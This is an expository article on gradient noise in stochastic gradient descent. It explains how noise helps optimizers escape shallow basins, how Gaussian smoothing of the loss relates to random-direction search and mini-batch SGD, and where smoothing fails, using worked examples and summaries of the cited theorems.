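# Noise in stochastic gradient descent: escape from shallow basins and the smoothed-landscape view

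## Gradient noise, basins and the terms used

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and close variants such as Adam are used to train nearly all neural networks. SGD improves a network through many small adjustments, each computed from a small random sample of the training data, so every adjustment contains some random error. Sampling began as a way to save computation, but many researchers now think the error also helps, because it can move the network out of mediocre solutions where an exact method would stop. This idea combines several claims, and its terms ("noise", "escape", "sharp", "shallow") change meaning from one paper to the next.

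### Gradient descent, mini-batches and gradient noise

A neural network has d adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a point x in a space of d dimensions. For training example i, a function fᵢ(x) measures the network's error on that example. The loss f(x) is the average of the fᵢ over all n examples. The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent steps the opposite way, again and again:

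xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η ∇f(xₜ)

The step size η, which many papers call the learning rate, scales every move.

Each of these moves requires a full pass through the data, and much of that work is wasted. Bottou (1991), in *Stochastic Gradient Learning in Neural Networks*, illustrates this with a training set that contains several copies of the same examples. The full gradient averages many identical terms, whereas a few random examples give a good estimate. Mini-batch SGD therefore draws a batch of B examples at random, averages their gradients and uses the average to take a step. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, put the usual batch size at 32 to 512 examples. The *gradient noise* is the difference between the gradient on the batch and the gradient on all the data. It averages to zero over the possible batches, so the average SGD step matches the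 full-gradient step, although almost every individual step deviates from it somewhat.

Larger batches give less noise, and *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) gives the standard argument for how much less. Along any one direction in parameter space, the gradient of a single random example equals the full gradient plus an error with mean zero and some variance v. The noise of a batch of B examples is the average of B such errors. The errors are independent, so their variances add and their sum has variance Bv. Dividing the sum by B divides its variance by B², which leaves v/B. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, is therefore √(v/B), so a batch four times as large halves σ.

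The independence in that argument holds exactly in online training, where the network sees each example once. Offline training repeats the same n examples, usually in batches without duplicates. For that case, *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zantedeschi and Muthuraman, 2026) multiplies the variance by a further factor of 1 − B/n. This factor is zero when the batch is the whole dataset, because the gradient then has no sampling noise. Keskar and colleagues compared batches of 256 with batches of a tenth of the data. For a dataset of 50,000 examples, the standard deviation of the noise is between four and five times as large with the smaller batch.

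The effect of gradient noise depends on the step size η as much as on the batch size B. Each step multiplies the noise by η, so it displaces the parameters at random by about ησ. Over 1/η steps, the gradient moves the parameters by an amount that hardly depends on η, while the random displacements, each with variance η²σ², add up to a variance of ησ². Since σ² = v/B, this total is proportional to η/B. Much of the theory treats this ratio as a temperature, by analogy with the random motion of molecules, and by this measure doubling the batch size has the same effect as halving the step size.

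### Basins, saddle points and the word "shallow"

The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape over the space of parameters. A local minimum is a point with no lower point nearby, and it is *spurious* if its loss is above the lowest attainable. The *basin* of a minimum is the set of points from which noiseless descent with very small steps ends at that minimum.

*The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these terms with the three-hump camel, a function of two variables whose gradient vanishes at five points. Three are minima, one global and two spurious. The other two are *saddle points*, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others, as a mountain pass does. Curves through the two saddle points divide the plane into three basins. Noiseless descent never crosses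 these curves, but SGD does. In one run that started in the middle basin, the noise first carried the parameters to the spurious minimum on the side away from the global minimum, and only much later to the global minimum.

Saddle points also slow an optimizer down, but it can leave one by drifting onto a path that already leads down, whereas it has to climb to leave a basin. A proof that noise helps at saddles is therefore no evidence about basins. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, point out that guarantees of quick escape cover only strict saddles, which have a direction of clear downward curvature. At a degenerate saddle, the descent is so flat at first that second derivatives do not reveal it. They also study a family of models in which, under a condition on the size of the parameters, every local minimum is global.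 Theorists call such a landscape "benign", but efficient training still cannot reach some targets in these models.

A basin's *depth*, or barrier height, is how far the loss must rise before the optimizer can leave. Its *width* is how far it extends in parameter space, and its *sharpness* is how strongly the loss curves at the bottom.

A made-up example with a single parameter shows why depth and width need separating. The step size is 0.01. One basin is 100 units wide, with a rim only 0.01 above its floor, and another is 1 unit wide and 5 deep. With σ = 1, the noise moves the parameter by about 0.01 per step. In the narrow basin the slope pushes it back by about 0.1 per step, ten times as much, so the optimizer stays there for any practical length of time. In the wide basin the slope is so slight that the parameter moves almost freely and crosses the rim after some tens of millions of steps.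 With σ = 100, the optimizer leaves the narrow basin first, because a single step can move the parameter about 1 unit. It gets out of the narrow basin in one or two steps, while the wide basin still takes around 2,500.

The exact measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the d-by-d table of second derivatives), but computing it for a large network takes a lot of computation. Keskar and colleagues instead use the largest rise in the loss within a small box around the solution. They also found that the loss around a sharp minimum of a neural network rose steeply along only around 5% of directions and stayed nearly flat along the others. Papers often use "sharp" to mean "narrow" as well. For instance, *An Alternative View* (Kleinberg, Li and Yuan, 2018) uses it for minima of small diameter. Sharpness and narrowness usually occur together, but a basin can curve strongly at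 its very bottom and have long, gentle slopes farther out.

"Shallow" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. Azizian and colleagues use "shallow local minima" for basins of small depth. Keskar and colleagues call some of their networks "shallow" because they have few layers, and *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) uses "shallow nets" in the same sense. A theorem about shallow networks may therefore not concern shallow basins. It is safer to call a network with one hidden layer a two-layer network and to keep "shallow" for basins.

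### Three sources of noise

Theorems about "noisy gradient descent" cover at least three different algorithms.

The noise in ordinary SGD comes from sampling the data. Its covariance, the matrix that gives its variance in every direction, is the covariance of the individual examples' gradients divided by the batch size B, and it changes as the weights change. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) describes an extreme case in which the network fits every training example perfectly, so every example's gradient is zero and the noise disappears.

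Sampling noise also differs by direction. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, argue that near a minimum its covariance is roughly the Hessian divided by B, so the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. They measured a correlation of up to 0.999 between the two matrices in a three-layer network trained on images of handwritten digits. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves a similar proportionality, up to constants, for the model it studies. The rule cannot hold everywhere, because when a model fits its data perfectly the noise vanishes but the curvature generally remains. For this reason, *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* warns that the approximation can easily break down.

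Noise can also come from outside the data. In *Langevin dynamics*, the optimizer takes a gradient step and then adds Gaussian noise, usually equally strong in every direction and at every point. This noise does not fade as the fit improves. In the analysis by Tsipory and colleagues, the bound on the expected loss falls exponentially, but only to a value above zero. Reaching zero loss, which they prove for two-layer networks, requires eventually switching the noise off. Added noise is also a useful experimental control. *A Walk with SGD* (2018) uses the full gradient plus equal noise in all directions as its null hypothesis to test whether the particular structure of sampling noise matters.

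*Weight perturbation* puts the randomness in a different place. The optimizer displaces the parameters at random, computes the gradient at the displaced point, and applies that gradient to the original parameters:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η ∇f(xₜ + s·u)

Here u is a random direction and s sets the size of the displacement. The formula resembles those of the other two methods. With sampling noise or added noise, however, the step from a given point averages to the gradient of f at that point, whereas under weight perturbation it averages to the gradient of a smoothed loss fₛ. The value of fₛ at each point is the mean of f over random displacements of radius s.

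Results for one kind of noise do not always hold for another, and escape from basins shows this most clearly. In the theory of Xie and colleagues, the escape time under added noise grows exponentially with the depth of the basin, and the exponent does not depend on the curvature at the bottom. Under sampling noise, the exponent is depth divided by curvature, with a further term for the curvature at the pass, so SGD leaves the sharper of two equally deep basins far sooner. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) studies minima so sharp that sampling noise alone destabilizes them, where the escape time grows only with the logarithm of the barrier height.

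Sampling noise is not always better at escaping than Langevin noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Wang and Jacot on deep linear networks, which consist only of matrix multiplications. Langevin noise can move such a network from a simpler, lower-rank solution back to a more complex one, but SGD noise cannot. A proof that Langevin dynamics eventually visits every region therefore does not show that SGD does.

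### The claim in three parts

Robbins and Monro (1951) began the study of stochastic approximation algorithms with *A Stochastic Approximation Method*. They treated noise as a nuisance and shrank their steps over time so that it would average out. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983) made randomness useful in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, which describes a method that imitates a slowly cooling solid and accepts some moves that make matters worse. Bottou argued, in a derivation he described as not rigorous, that SGD behaves in much the same way, with the step size as its temperature. The modern version of the belief that noise helps took hold after Keskar and colleagues found that large batches gave lower test accuracy than small ones on all six of their networks, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. They suggested that the noise of small batches pushes the parameters out of the basins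 of sharp minima.

That suggestion combines three claims, and each could be true without the others.

The *escape claim* is that noise lets the optimizer leave basins that would trap noiseless descent, especially shallow ones. The claim is about how long escape takes, since almost any noise allows escape if the run is long enough. It doesn't specify where the optimizer goes next. In the three-hump camel run, SGD left one spurious minimum for another that was lower but harder to escape, and the time it lost there made up most of the total.

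The *smoothing claim* is that SGD behaves approximately like noiseless descent on a blurred copy of the loss, in which narrow basins fade and wide ones survive. Kleinberg and colleagues gave this view its best-known form. Blurring can explain some escapes but not all. In the one-parameter example, blurring the loss over a distance of 1 unit leaves the shallow basin of width 100 almost unchanged, yet noise of that size still carries the optimizer out in a few thousand steps. Blurring can also do harm. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the point SGD converges towards need not be the best point of the original loss.

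The *better-networks claim* is that training with noise produces networks that perform better, usually on data they have not seen. This claim matters most in practice, and it does not follow from the other two, because an optimizer can move freely between basins and still end up with a network that is no better. Whether it holds may also depend on whether training is offline or online. Keskar and colleagues trained their networks offline, until the loss stopped improving. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) ran extensive online experiments with image and language data and found that small batches had no advantage except that each step took less computation.

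## Random-direction search as gradient descent on a smoothed function

The smoothing claim is an approximation for SGD, but it is an exact identity, provable in a few lines, for an older family of methods called *random-direction search*. These methods look for a low point of f without computing gradients. They displace the parameters at random, evaluate the loss at the displaced points and use the results to decide where to move. This helps when there is no gradient to compute. *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search* (Gao and Sener, 2022) gives the example of a search and rescue robot whose mechanics are too complex to model. Its designers can see whether an attempt succeeded, but they have no formula for the success rate that they could differentiate.

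The idea goes back to the 1960s, when Matyas and Rastrigin studied random search. Matyas's 1965 rule was to draw a point from a Gaussian distribution around the current one and move there if the loss was lower. According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work by Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), such methods existed for decades without any bound on how the computation they require grows with the number of parameters. Nesterov (2011) supplied one in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* by analyzing the smoothed function, and he and Spokoiny published the journal version in 2017.

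### Two formulas for the gradient

The smoothed function is

fₛ(x) = E[f(x + s·u)]

where u is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers and E denotes the average over all the values u can take. The radius s is the standard deviation of the displacement along each coordinate.

To find the gradient of fₛ, write y = x + s·u for the displaced point. Since y has a Gaussian distribution centred on x, the average is an integral over y:

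fₛ(x) = ∫ f(y)·p(y − x) dy, with p(z) = C·exp(−|z|²/2s²)

The constant C makes the weights p add up to 1. In this form x appears only in the weights, so the derivative never touches f. Moving x towards a point y raises the weight of y, and the chain rule gives the rate as p(y − x)·(y − x)/s². Therefore

∇fₛ(x) = ∫ f(y)·p(y − x)·(y − x)/s² dy

The integral is again an average over y, and y − x equals s·u, so one factor of s cancels:

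∇fₛ(x) = E[f(x + s·u)·u]/s

Luo, Xu and Dong (2020), in *Derivative-free global minimization for a class of multiple minima problems*, prove this formula by the same change of variable. We call it the value formula because it needs only values of f. It averages the displacements u, weighting each by the loss at the point it leads to, so the average points towards higher loss and a step in the opposite direction goes downhill on fₛ.

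There is also a gradient formula. Differentiating E[f(x + s·u)] directly, inside the average, gives

∇fₛ(x) = E[∇f(x + s·u)]

The gradient of the smoothed function is the average gradient of the original at displaced points. Kantas, Parpas and Pavliotis (2019) point out in *The sharp, the flat and the shallow* that the gradient at one randomly displaced point is therefore an unbiased estimate of ∇fₛ(x), so weight perturbation descends on fₛ on average.

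Unlike the gradient formula, the value formula remains correct when f has jumps. For example, if f is a function of one variable that equals 0 to the left of the origin and 1 to the right, its slope is 0 everywhere except at the jump, so the gradient formula gives 0. But the smoothed function is a ramp whose slope at the origin is about 0.4/s, and the value formula gives this slope exactly. A classifier's accuracy also changes only in jumps as its weights move.

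The value formula also covers Matyas's rule. Let g(y) be 1 where the loss at y is below the loss at the current point x, and 0 elsewhere. The average move under his rule is E[g(x + s·u)·s·u], which equals s²·∇gₛ(x). On average, his method therefore climbs the smoothed function gₛ, the probability that a random displacement improves the loss, rather than descending fₛ.

### One-sided and paired estimators

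The simplest way to use the value formula is to draw one u, compute f(x + s·u)·u/s and treat the result as the gradient. This works on average but is extremely noisy. If the loss is 2 and s is 0.01, each coordinate of the estimate contains a random term of typical size 200, however small the true gradient. Expanding f around x shows where this term comes from. With H for the Hessian, the estimate is

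f(x)·u/s + (∇f·u)·u + (s/2)·(uᵀHu)·u + …

The first term averages to zero because u does, yet its size grows without limit as s shrinks. Since E[u] = 0, subtracting any fixed number from the loss leaves the average estimate unchanged. Such a number is a *baseline*, and f(x) is the natural choice. It gives the one-sided estimator

[f(x + s·u) − f(x)]·u/s

in which the first term has gone. The difference of losses now shrinks along with s, so the estimate no longer blows up.

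The paired estimator, which some papers call antithetic, evaluates the loss on both sides of x:

[f(x + s·u) − f(x − s·u)]·u/(2s)

The paired estimator has the same average as the one-sided estimator because −u is as likely as u. The subtraction removes the f(x) term, the Hessian term, and every later term that is the same for u and −u. Nesterov gives the example of f(x) = |x| at its minimum, the origin, where the one-sided estimator does badly. The one-sided estimate there is |u|·u, whose squared length averages d(d + 2), although the gradient of fₛ at the origin is zero. The paired estimate is zero for every u.

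The same subtraction matters when the loss is noisy, as it is on a mini-batch. If both evaluations use the same batch, most of the batch's error cancels. If they use different batches, each with an independent error of standard deviation τ in the loss, the paired estimate has an extra error of τ/(√2·s) in every coordinate, which grows as s shrinks.

Many papers call these estimators evolution strategies. Gao and Sener reserve that name for methods that also adapt the spread of the random displacements, and treat methods with a fixed spread as Gaussian smoothing.

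### What "equivalent" means

Random-direction search is equivalent to descent on fₛ in the sense that its average step from any point x, taken over all the directions it might draw, is exactly −η∇fₛ(x). This holds for every s, large or small. Gasnikov and colleagues call this the central shift in perspective. An ordinary finite difference gives a biased estimate of the gradient of f, whereas the random estimators are exact, on average, for the gradient of fₛ, a different function close to f.

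When each step uses only one random direction u, however, the method can only move forwards or backwards along u. In a million dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 0.001, so almost all of each move is perpendicular to the gradient. The average path over many steps also doesn't match the path of noiseless descent on fₛ, because the average of the gradients at scattered points is generally not the gradient at their average position.

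Random-direction search is therefore *stochastic* gradient descent on fₛ, and it can escape a basin of f in two ways. Smoothing may have removed the basin, so that fₛ slopes away from that region. Or fₛ may still have a basin there, and the noise in the steps carries the optimizer out of it. An escape alone does not show which happened, but averaging each step over more directions can, because it reduces the noise without changing fₛ.

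Luo and colleagues similarly distinguish smoothing from added noise. A smoothed gradient contains information about the loss over a region, but random noise is independent of the loss.

### The cost of many dimensions

When s is small, both estimators reduce to (∇f·u)·u, and the size of their error follows from a short calculation. Let G be the length of ∇f. A Gaussian vector has no preferred direction, so the first axis can point along ∇f without changing anything. The estimate is then G·u₁·u, and its squared length is

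G²·u₁²·(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²)

The average of u₁⁴ is 3, and the average of u₁²·uⱼ² is 1 for each of the other d − 1 coordinates. The estimate's squared length therefore averages (d + 2)·G². Subtracting G², the squared length of the average estimate, leaves a variance of (d + 1)·G². Averaging over K independent directions divides the variance by K, as Gao and Sener also find. With a million parameters and 100 directions per step, the error is about 100 times as long as the gradient.

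The method can still make progress if its steps are short enough. Suppose the curvature of f is at most L in every direction. A step of size η then changes the loss, on average, by at most

−η·G² + (L/2)·η²·(d + 2)·G²

The best step size is η = 1/(L(d + 2)), which guarantees an average decrease of G²/(2L(d + 2)). Gradient descent with its best step guarantees G²/(2L), so the random method needs about d + 2 times as many steps. For smooth convex functions, which never curve downward, Nesterov proves that the random method needs more steps by a factor of order d. On a standard hard quadratic function, at the highest accuracy he tested, gradient descent took 7,654 steps and the random method took about 31,058 blocks of d steps each. He suggests that the remaining factor of four comes from his step size, which was about four times smaller than the one above.

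Better estimators do not remove the factor of d in general. Gasnikov and colleagues cite a lower bound for smooth convex functions that applies to every method using exact loss values, including randomized ones. Over a wide range of accuracies, this bound matches the number of loss evaluations that Nesterov's accelerated method needs, including the factor of d. Advance knowledge of where the minimum lies can reduce the factor. A suitably adapted method reduces it to about √d if the absolute values of the minimum's coordinates have a sum with a known bound, a condition that favours solutions with few large coordinates.

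Changing the distribution of u helps less. Gao and Sener replace the Gaussian numbers with random signs, which lowers the variance from (d + 1)·G² to (d − 1)·G², a negligible gain when d is large. They also shrink the random numbers by an amount that depends on d and K. For small s this multiplies the whole estimate by a constant, so it has the same effect as a smaller step size. *Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-order Methods via Exponentially-shifted Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) combines Gaussian with exponential random numbers, which gives smaller bounds on the size of the estimate and a better dependence on d.

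Where gradients are available, the gradient formula avoids most of this difficulty. A single displaced gradient has a variance of about s²·tr(H²), where H is the Hessian and tr(H²) is the sum of the diagonal entries of H². This variance vanishes as s shrinks, whereas the variance of the value-based estimators does not. Recent work that uses random directions to train large language models from loss values alone gives up this advantage.

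### How far the smoothed function is from the original

Because the method descends on fₛ, the gap between fₛ and f matters. Nesterov bounds this gap in two cases, both with short proofs.

If f never changes faster than M per unit of distance, a displacement s·u changes the loss by at most M·s·|u|. The average length of u is at most √d, so

|fₛ(x) − f(x)| ≤ s·M·√d

If the gradient of f changes by at most L per unit of distance, the term of f that is linear in u averages to zero and the rest is at most (L/2)·s²·|u|². The average of |u|² is exactly d, so

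|fₛ(x) − f(x)| ≤ (s²/2)·L·d

The bowl f(x) = (L/2)·|x|² reaches the second bound exactly, so no smaller bound can hold for all such functions. Smoothing raises this bowl by the same constant at every point, which leaves its gradient and the location of its minimum unchanged. A large gap between f and fₛ therefore does not mean that smoothing has moved the minimum.

The gap between the gradient of the smoothed function and ∇f(x) is more informative. Nesterov bounds it by (s/2)·L·(d + 3)^(3/2). The gradient formula gives the tighter bound s·L·√d, because each displaced gradient differs from ∇f(x) by at most L·s·|u| and the average of |u| is at most √d.

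For small s, expanding f to second order shows what smoothing adds:

fₛ(x) ≈ f(x) + (s²/2)·tr H(x)

The trace of the Hessian is the sum of the curvatures along all d axes, so a little smoothing penalizes curvature. If two minima have equal loss, smoothing raises the one with the larger trace more. Nesterov bounds the error of this formula by a multiple of s³·(d + 3)^(3/2) for functions whose Hessian changes at a limited rate.

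Starnes, Dereventsov and Webster (2024) describe smoothing as heat flow in *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)*. At any radius s, the smoothed function fₛ changes with s at the rate s·tr Hₛ, where Hₛ is the Hessian of fₛ, so peaks sink and hollows fill in as s grows. Smoothing by s₁ and then by s₂ is the same as smoothing once by √(s₁² + s₂²).

Much of the theory keeps the smoothing radius s tiny. Nesterov's experiment on the quadratic function used a radius of about 0.000009, so fₛ closely approximates f. Guarantees for such small radii are about estimating ordinary gradients. They are not evidence that smoothing removes basins, which requires a radius that is not tiny compared with the basins.

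### A ripple on a bowl

A function of one variable shows both what a larger radius can do and what it can spoil:

f(x) = x²/2 + 0.1·cos(10x)

Its slope is x − sin(10x), which is zero at seven points. The global minima are at x = ±0.285, where f is about −0.055, and the spurious minima are at x = ±0.842, where f is about 0.301. There is a local maximum at x = 0, where f = 0.1. The barriers between the spurious and global minima peak at x = ±0.707, where f is about 0.321. An optimizer in a spurious minimum therefore has to climb only 0.020 to get out, but gradient descent with very small steps never does.

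Smoothing treats the two parts of f separately. The bowl x²/2 gains the constant s²/2. The ripple keeps its shape and position but shrinks, because the average of cos(10x + 10s·u) over a Gaussian u is exp(−50s²)·cos(10x). Hence

fₛ(x) = x²/2 + s²/2 + 0.1·exp(−50s²)·cos(10x)

| Radius s | Height of the ripple, relative to f | Lowest minima of fₛ | Spurious minima of fₛ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ±0.285 | ±0.842, barrier 0.020 |
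| 0.05 | 0.88 | ±0.282 | ±0.822, barrier 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | ±0.268 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | ±0.131 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | none |

The curvature of fₛ is 1 − 10·exp(−50s²)·cos(10x), so fₛ is convex when exp(−50s²) is at most 0.1, that is, when s is at least √(ln 10/50) ≈ 0.215. The spurious minima disappear at a smaller radius, about 0.071. Between the two radii fₛ is not convex, but noiseless descent from any starting point except x = 0 still reaches one of its two lowest minima. Convexity is therefore sufficient for escaping the spurious minima but not necessary, and it requires about three times the smoothing radius.

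The drawback of smoothing is that it moves the lowest minima. As s grows from 0.071 to 0.215, the two lowest minima of fₛ move towards each other, and at 0.215 they merge at x = 0. An optimizer that minimizes fₛ perfectly then stops at a local maximum of f, where the loss is 0.155 above the global minimum. This point is still better than the spurious minima, and it is a good place to continue from with a smaller radius, since gradient descent on f from any nearby point reaches a global minimum. Methods that shrink s in stages rely on this.

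The small-s formula fails on this example at the radii that matter. It replaces the factor exp(−50s²) with 1 − 50s², which at s = 0.215 is about −1.3 instead of 0.1, so it inverts the ripple when smoothing has actually almost removed it. The trace formula describes only a preference for low curvature, which is a different effect from the removal of a basin.

Tran, Du and Zhang (2023), in *Convergence analysis for a nonlocal gradient descent method via directional Gaussian smoothing*, study the general case of a convex function with small waves on it. They prove that with a radius of about one wavelength, the optimizer converges to a neighbourhood of the convex function's minimum, with a size proportional to the wavelength. The ripple has a wavelength of 0.63, so the radius that makes the smoothed function convex is about a third of a wavelength. Their method smooths f separately along each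 of d perpendicular lines and combines the d slopes, rather than following the gradient of fₛ, because random samples estimate the full d-dimensional average too inaccurately at large radii. Each step takes several loss evaluations per parameter, which is practical for hundreds of parameters but not for billions.

### Where smoothing fails

The ripple is a favourable case, since its global minima lie near the bottom of a wide bowl. Smoothing can remove a global minimum that is narrow and lies elsewhere. An example is the bowl x²/2 with a Gaussian-shaped well of depth 10 and width 0.1 cut into it at x = 3. The bottom of the well, where the loss is about −5.5, is by far the lowest point. With s = 1, the well's depth falls to about 1 and its width grows to about 1, so its sides are too gentle to hold the optimizer against the slope of the bowl. The only minimum of fₛ is then near x = 0.04, where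 f is almost exactly 0.

This gets much worse in higher dimensions. Smoothing a round Gaussian well of width w multiplies its depth by (1 + s²/w²)^(−d/2). When s equals w, the well keeps 71% of its depth in one dimension and about one part in 10¹⁵ in 100 dimensions.

Some functions never become convex, however large the smoothing radius s. *Tackling benign nonconvexity with smoothing and stochastic gradients* (2022) gives the example x² + a·x·sin(bx), whose waves grow taller with distance from the origin. Smoothing multiplies the waves by exp(−b²s²/2), but for any nonzero a and b they still grow, and far enough out their downward curvature exceeds the upward curvature of x². As with the ripple, smoothing can still help without making the function convex. If ab is at least 2, the original function has infinitely many spurious minima. Once s exceeds √(2·ln(ab/2))/b, the smoothed function slopes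 down towards the origin everywhere beyond some distance, so it has no spurious minima farther out. With a = 1 and b = 10, the radius required is about 0.18.

Starnes and colleagues prove that no amount of smoothing makes a bounded non-convex function convex. Smoothing keeps the function within its bounds, and a bounded convex function on the whole space must be constant. A classifier's error rate always lies between 0 and 1, so its smoothed version is never convex. They also report an earlier finding that smoothing can create an artificial minimum between two sharp valleys, as it does at x = 0 in the ripple.

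In high dimensions, smoothing reaches much farther than the radius s suggests. The squared length of s·u averages s²d, so a typical displacement has length s√d, and the lengths hardly vary. With a million parameters and s = 0.01, nearly every displaced point lies 10 units from x, to within a few hundredths, although each coordinate moves by only about 0.01. These points all fall outside a ball-shaped basin of radius 1 but inside a box-shaped basin that extends 1 unit from x along every coordinate. Knowing s and the width of a basin along one direction is therefore not enough to tell whether smoothing will erase it.

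Even with exact gradients of fₛ, the method's speed would still depend on d. *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2021) proves that, on some simple convex functions, gradient descent with a constant step size on a randomly smoothed function needs a number of steps that grows strongly with d. This slowdown is separate from the effect of noise in the gradient estimators.

Smoothing also cannot find a minimum when the loss elsewhere contains no information about where it is. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (Danilova, Dvurechensky and colleagues, 2020) presents a classical construction that divides a d-dimensional cube into small cells. The function is zero everywhere except in one cell, where it dips to a small negative value. Any method that relies on values and derivatives at the points it visits has to try every cell to be sure of finding the dip,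 and with 10 cells along each side and 100 dimensions there are 10¹⁰⁰ cells. The smoothed function does slope towards the dip, but a random-direction estimate is zero unless a displaced point lands in the right cell. Smoothing helps when the loss has a large-scale shape that leads towards good solutions, like the bowl beneath the ripple.

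## Mini-batch SGD as approximate descent on a smoothed function

Kleinberg and colleagues found a smoothing effect in SGD by tracking a point other than the iterate x from step to step. The average step from x itself follows the slope of the original loss, so it does not show this effect.

### Following the point before the noise

An SGD step amounts to a full-gradient step followed by a random displacement. Write ωₜ for the gradient noise at step t and yₜ for the point between the two parts:

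yₜ = xₜ − η∇f(xₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = yₜ − ηωₜ

SGD never computes y, which serves only the analysis. The next such point is yₜ₊₁ = xₜ₊₁ − η∇f(xₜ₊₁), and substituting for xₜ₊₁ gives

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − ηωₜ − η∇f(yₜ − ηωₜ)

The noise averages to zero, so the middle term drops out of the average. The last term contains the gradient at a randomly displaced point, as in weight perturbation, and by the gradient formula its average is the gradient of a smoothed function:

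E[yₜ₊₁] = yₜ − η∇gₜ(yₜ), where gₜ(y) = E[f(y − ηωₜ)]

The function gₜ is f blurred with η times the gradient noise. The distribution of this scaled noise is the *kernel* of the blur, and its radius is s = ησ when the gradient noise has standard deviation σ in each direction. The noise of one step displaces the point at which SGD computes the next gradient, so from a given y, the next y follows the slope of gₜ on average, although from a given x, the next x still follows the slope of f on average.

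Since σ = √(v/B), the radius is η√(v/B). This differs from the temperature, which is proportional to η/B. Doubling both the step size and the batch size leaves the temperature unchanged but multiplies the radius by √2. Experiments could therefore separate the effect of smoothing from that of accumulated noise.

Sato and Iiduka (2023), in *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions*, obtain the same dependence on η and √B and extend it to noise with occasional very large values. They use this result to explain why training with large batches ends in sharp minima, which the kernel is then too narrow to remove. *A continuous-time analysis of distributed stochastic gradient* (2018) applies the derivation to several copies of SGD that run in parallel and pull one another together. This coupling averages out part of the noise, which weakens the smoothing.

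### One-point convexity and the theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues do not require the smoothed function to be convex. Their main assumption is *one-point convexity*: there is a fixed target x* such that, wherever y is, the downhill direction of the smoothed function has a positive component towards x*. In symbols, for every x and the corresponding y = x − η∇f(x),

⟨−∇E[f(y − ηω)], x* − y⟩ ≥ c·|x* − y|²

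The noise ω is drawn from the noise distribution at x, the brackets denote the inner product, and the constant c > 0 measures how strongly the slope points towards the target x*. A function that satisfies this condition without smoothing has no local minimum other than x*.

The theorem also assumes that ∇f changes by at most L per unit of distance, that no noise vector is longer than r, and that η is smaller than 1/(2L), c/L² and 1/(2c). Two constants determine the result:

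λ = 2ηc − η²L²

b = η²r²(1 + ηL)²

With probability at least 1/2, the squared distance from y to x* is at most 20b/λ after T₁ = ln(λ|y₀ − x*|²/b)/λ steps, and it stays below a constant times log(T₂)·b/λ for the next T₂ steps.

The proof starts with a single step. One-point convexity shrinks the squared distance to the target, while the length of the step and the noise increase it. Together they give

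E|yₜ₊₁ − x*|² ≤ (1 − λ)·|yₜ − x*|² + b

Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that the average squared distance is at most 2b/λ after T₁ steps. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds ten times its average with probability at most 0.1, so the squared distance is below 20b/λ with probability at least 0.9. The rest of the proof shows that y stays close, using Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random steps can drift. The chance of leaving the region is at most 4/(9T₂) per step, and so at most 4/9 over T₂ steps. Both parts therefore hold with probability at least 0.9 × 5/9 = 1/2.

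The condition η < c/L² makes λ larger than ηc, so b/λ is at most about 2ηr²/c. If the noise is fixed, a shorter step gives a tighter guarantee. But the smoothing radius is about ηr, and if it must stay large enough to remove the spurious minima, a shorter step gives a looser guarantee.

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a spiky but roughly bowl-shaped function of one variable, running SGD from 100 random starting points at each noise level. With little noise, some runs ended in spurious minima, while with a lot of noise the runs behaved like random walks. An intermediate level brought all of them near the target, mostly within 1.5 units of it. The researchers then restarted the runs from there with less noise to get closer.

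### What the training runs showed

The theorem applies to neural networks only if their losses satisfy the assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers, a 34-layer ResNet with about 1.2 million parameters and a 100-layer DenseNet with about 0.8 million. They trained each five times for 300 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled photographs. At the start of each epoch, they computed the inner product of the downhill direction with the direction to the run's final point. The lowest value among the five runs was positive at every plotted epoch, except early in the DenseNet runs on CIFAR-10.

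To test the smoothed version, they drew 100 random points within 0.5 of each epoch's position, a radius longer than any single SGD step in these runs. The inner products at these points were also positive and varied little. Sampling points one SGD step away gave similar results.

The final point of a run is a doubtful target, because any path must on the whole move towards where it ends. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and address it with smaller networks of about 10,000 parameters. They trained each network for 10 epochs, then continued from that point with 50 random seeds, which gave 50 final points at least 40 units apart. Nearly every downhill direction on any path had a positive component towards each of the 50 endpoints. The exceptions were 0.1% of the inner products for DenseNet and 2 out of 343,000 for ResNet.

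This is good evidence that the paths run down a broad common slope, but weaker evidence for the theorem, which requires a single target. One-point convexity cannot hold everywhere for two targets, because on the line between them the slope would have to point in opposite directions. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that SGD rarely visits such places. They attribute the variety of endpoints to a step size of 0.1, which is too large for SGD to settle. When they cut it to 0.01, the runs settled into nearby minima.

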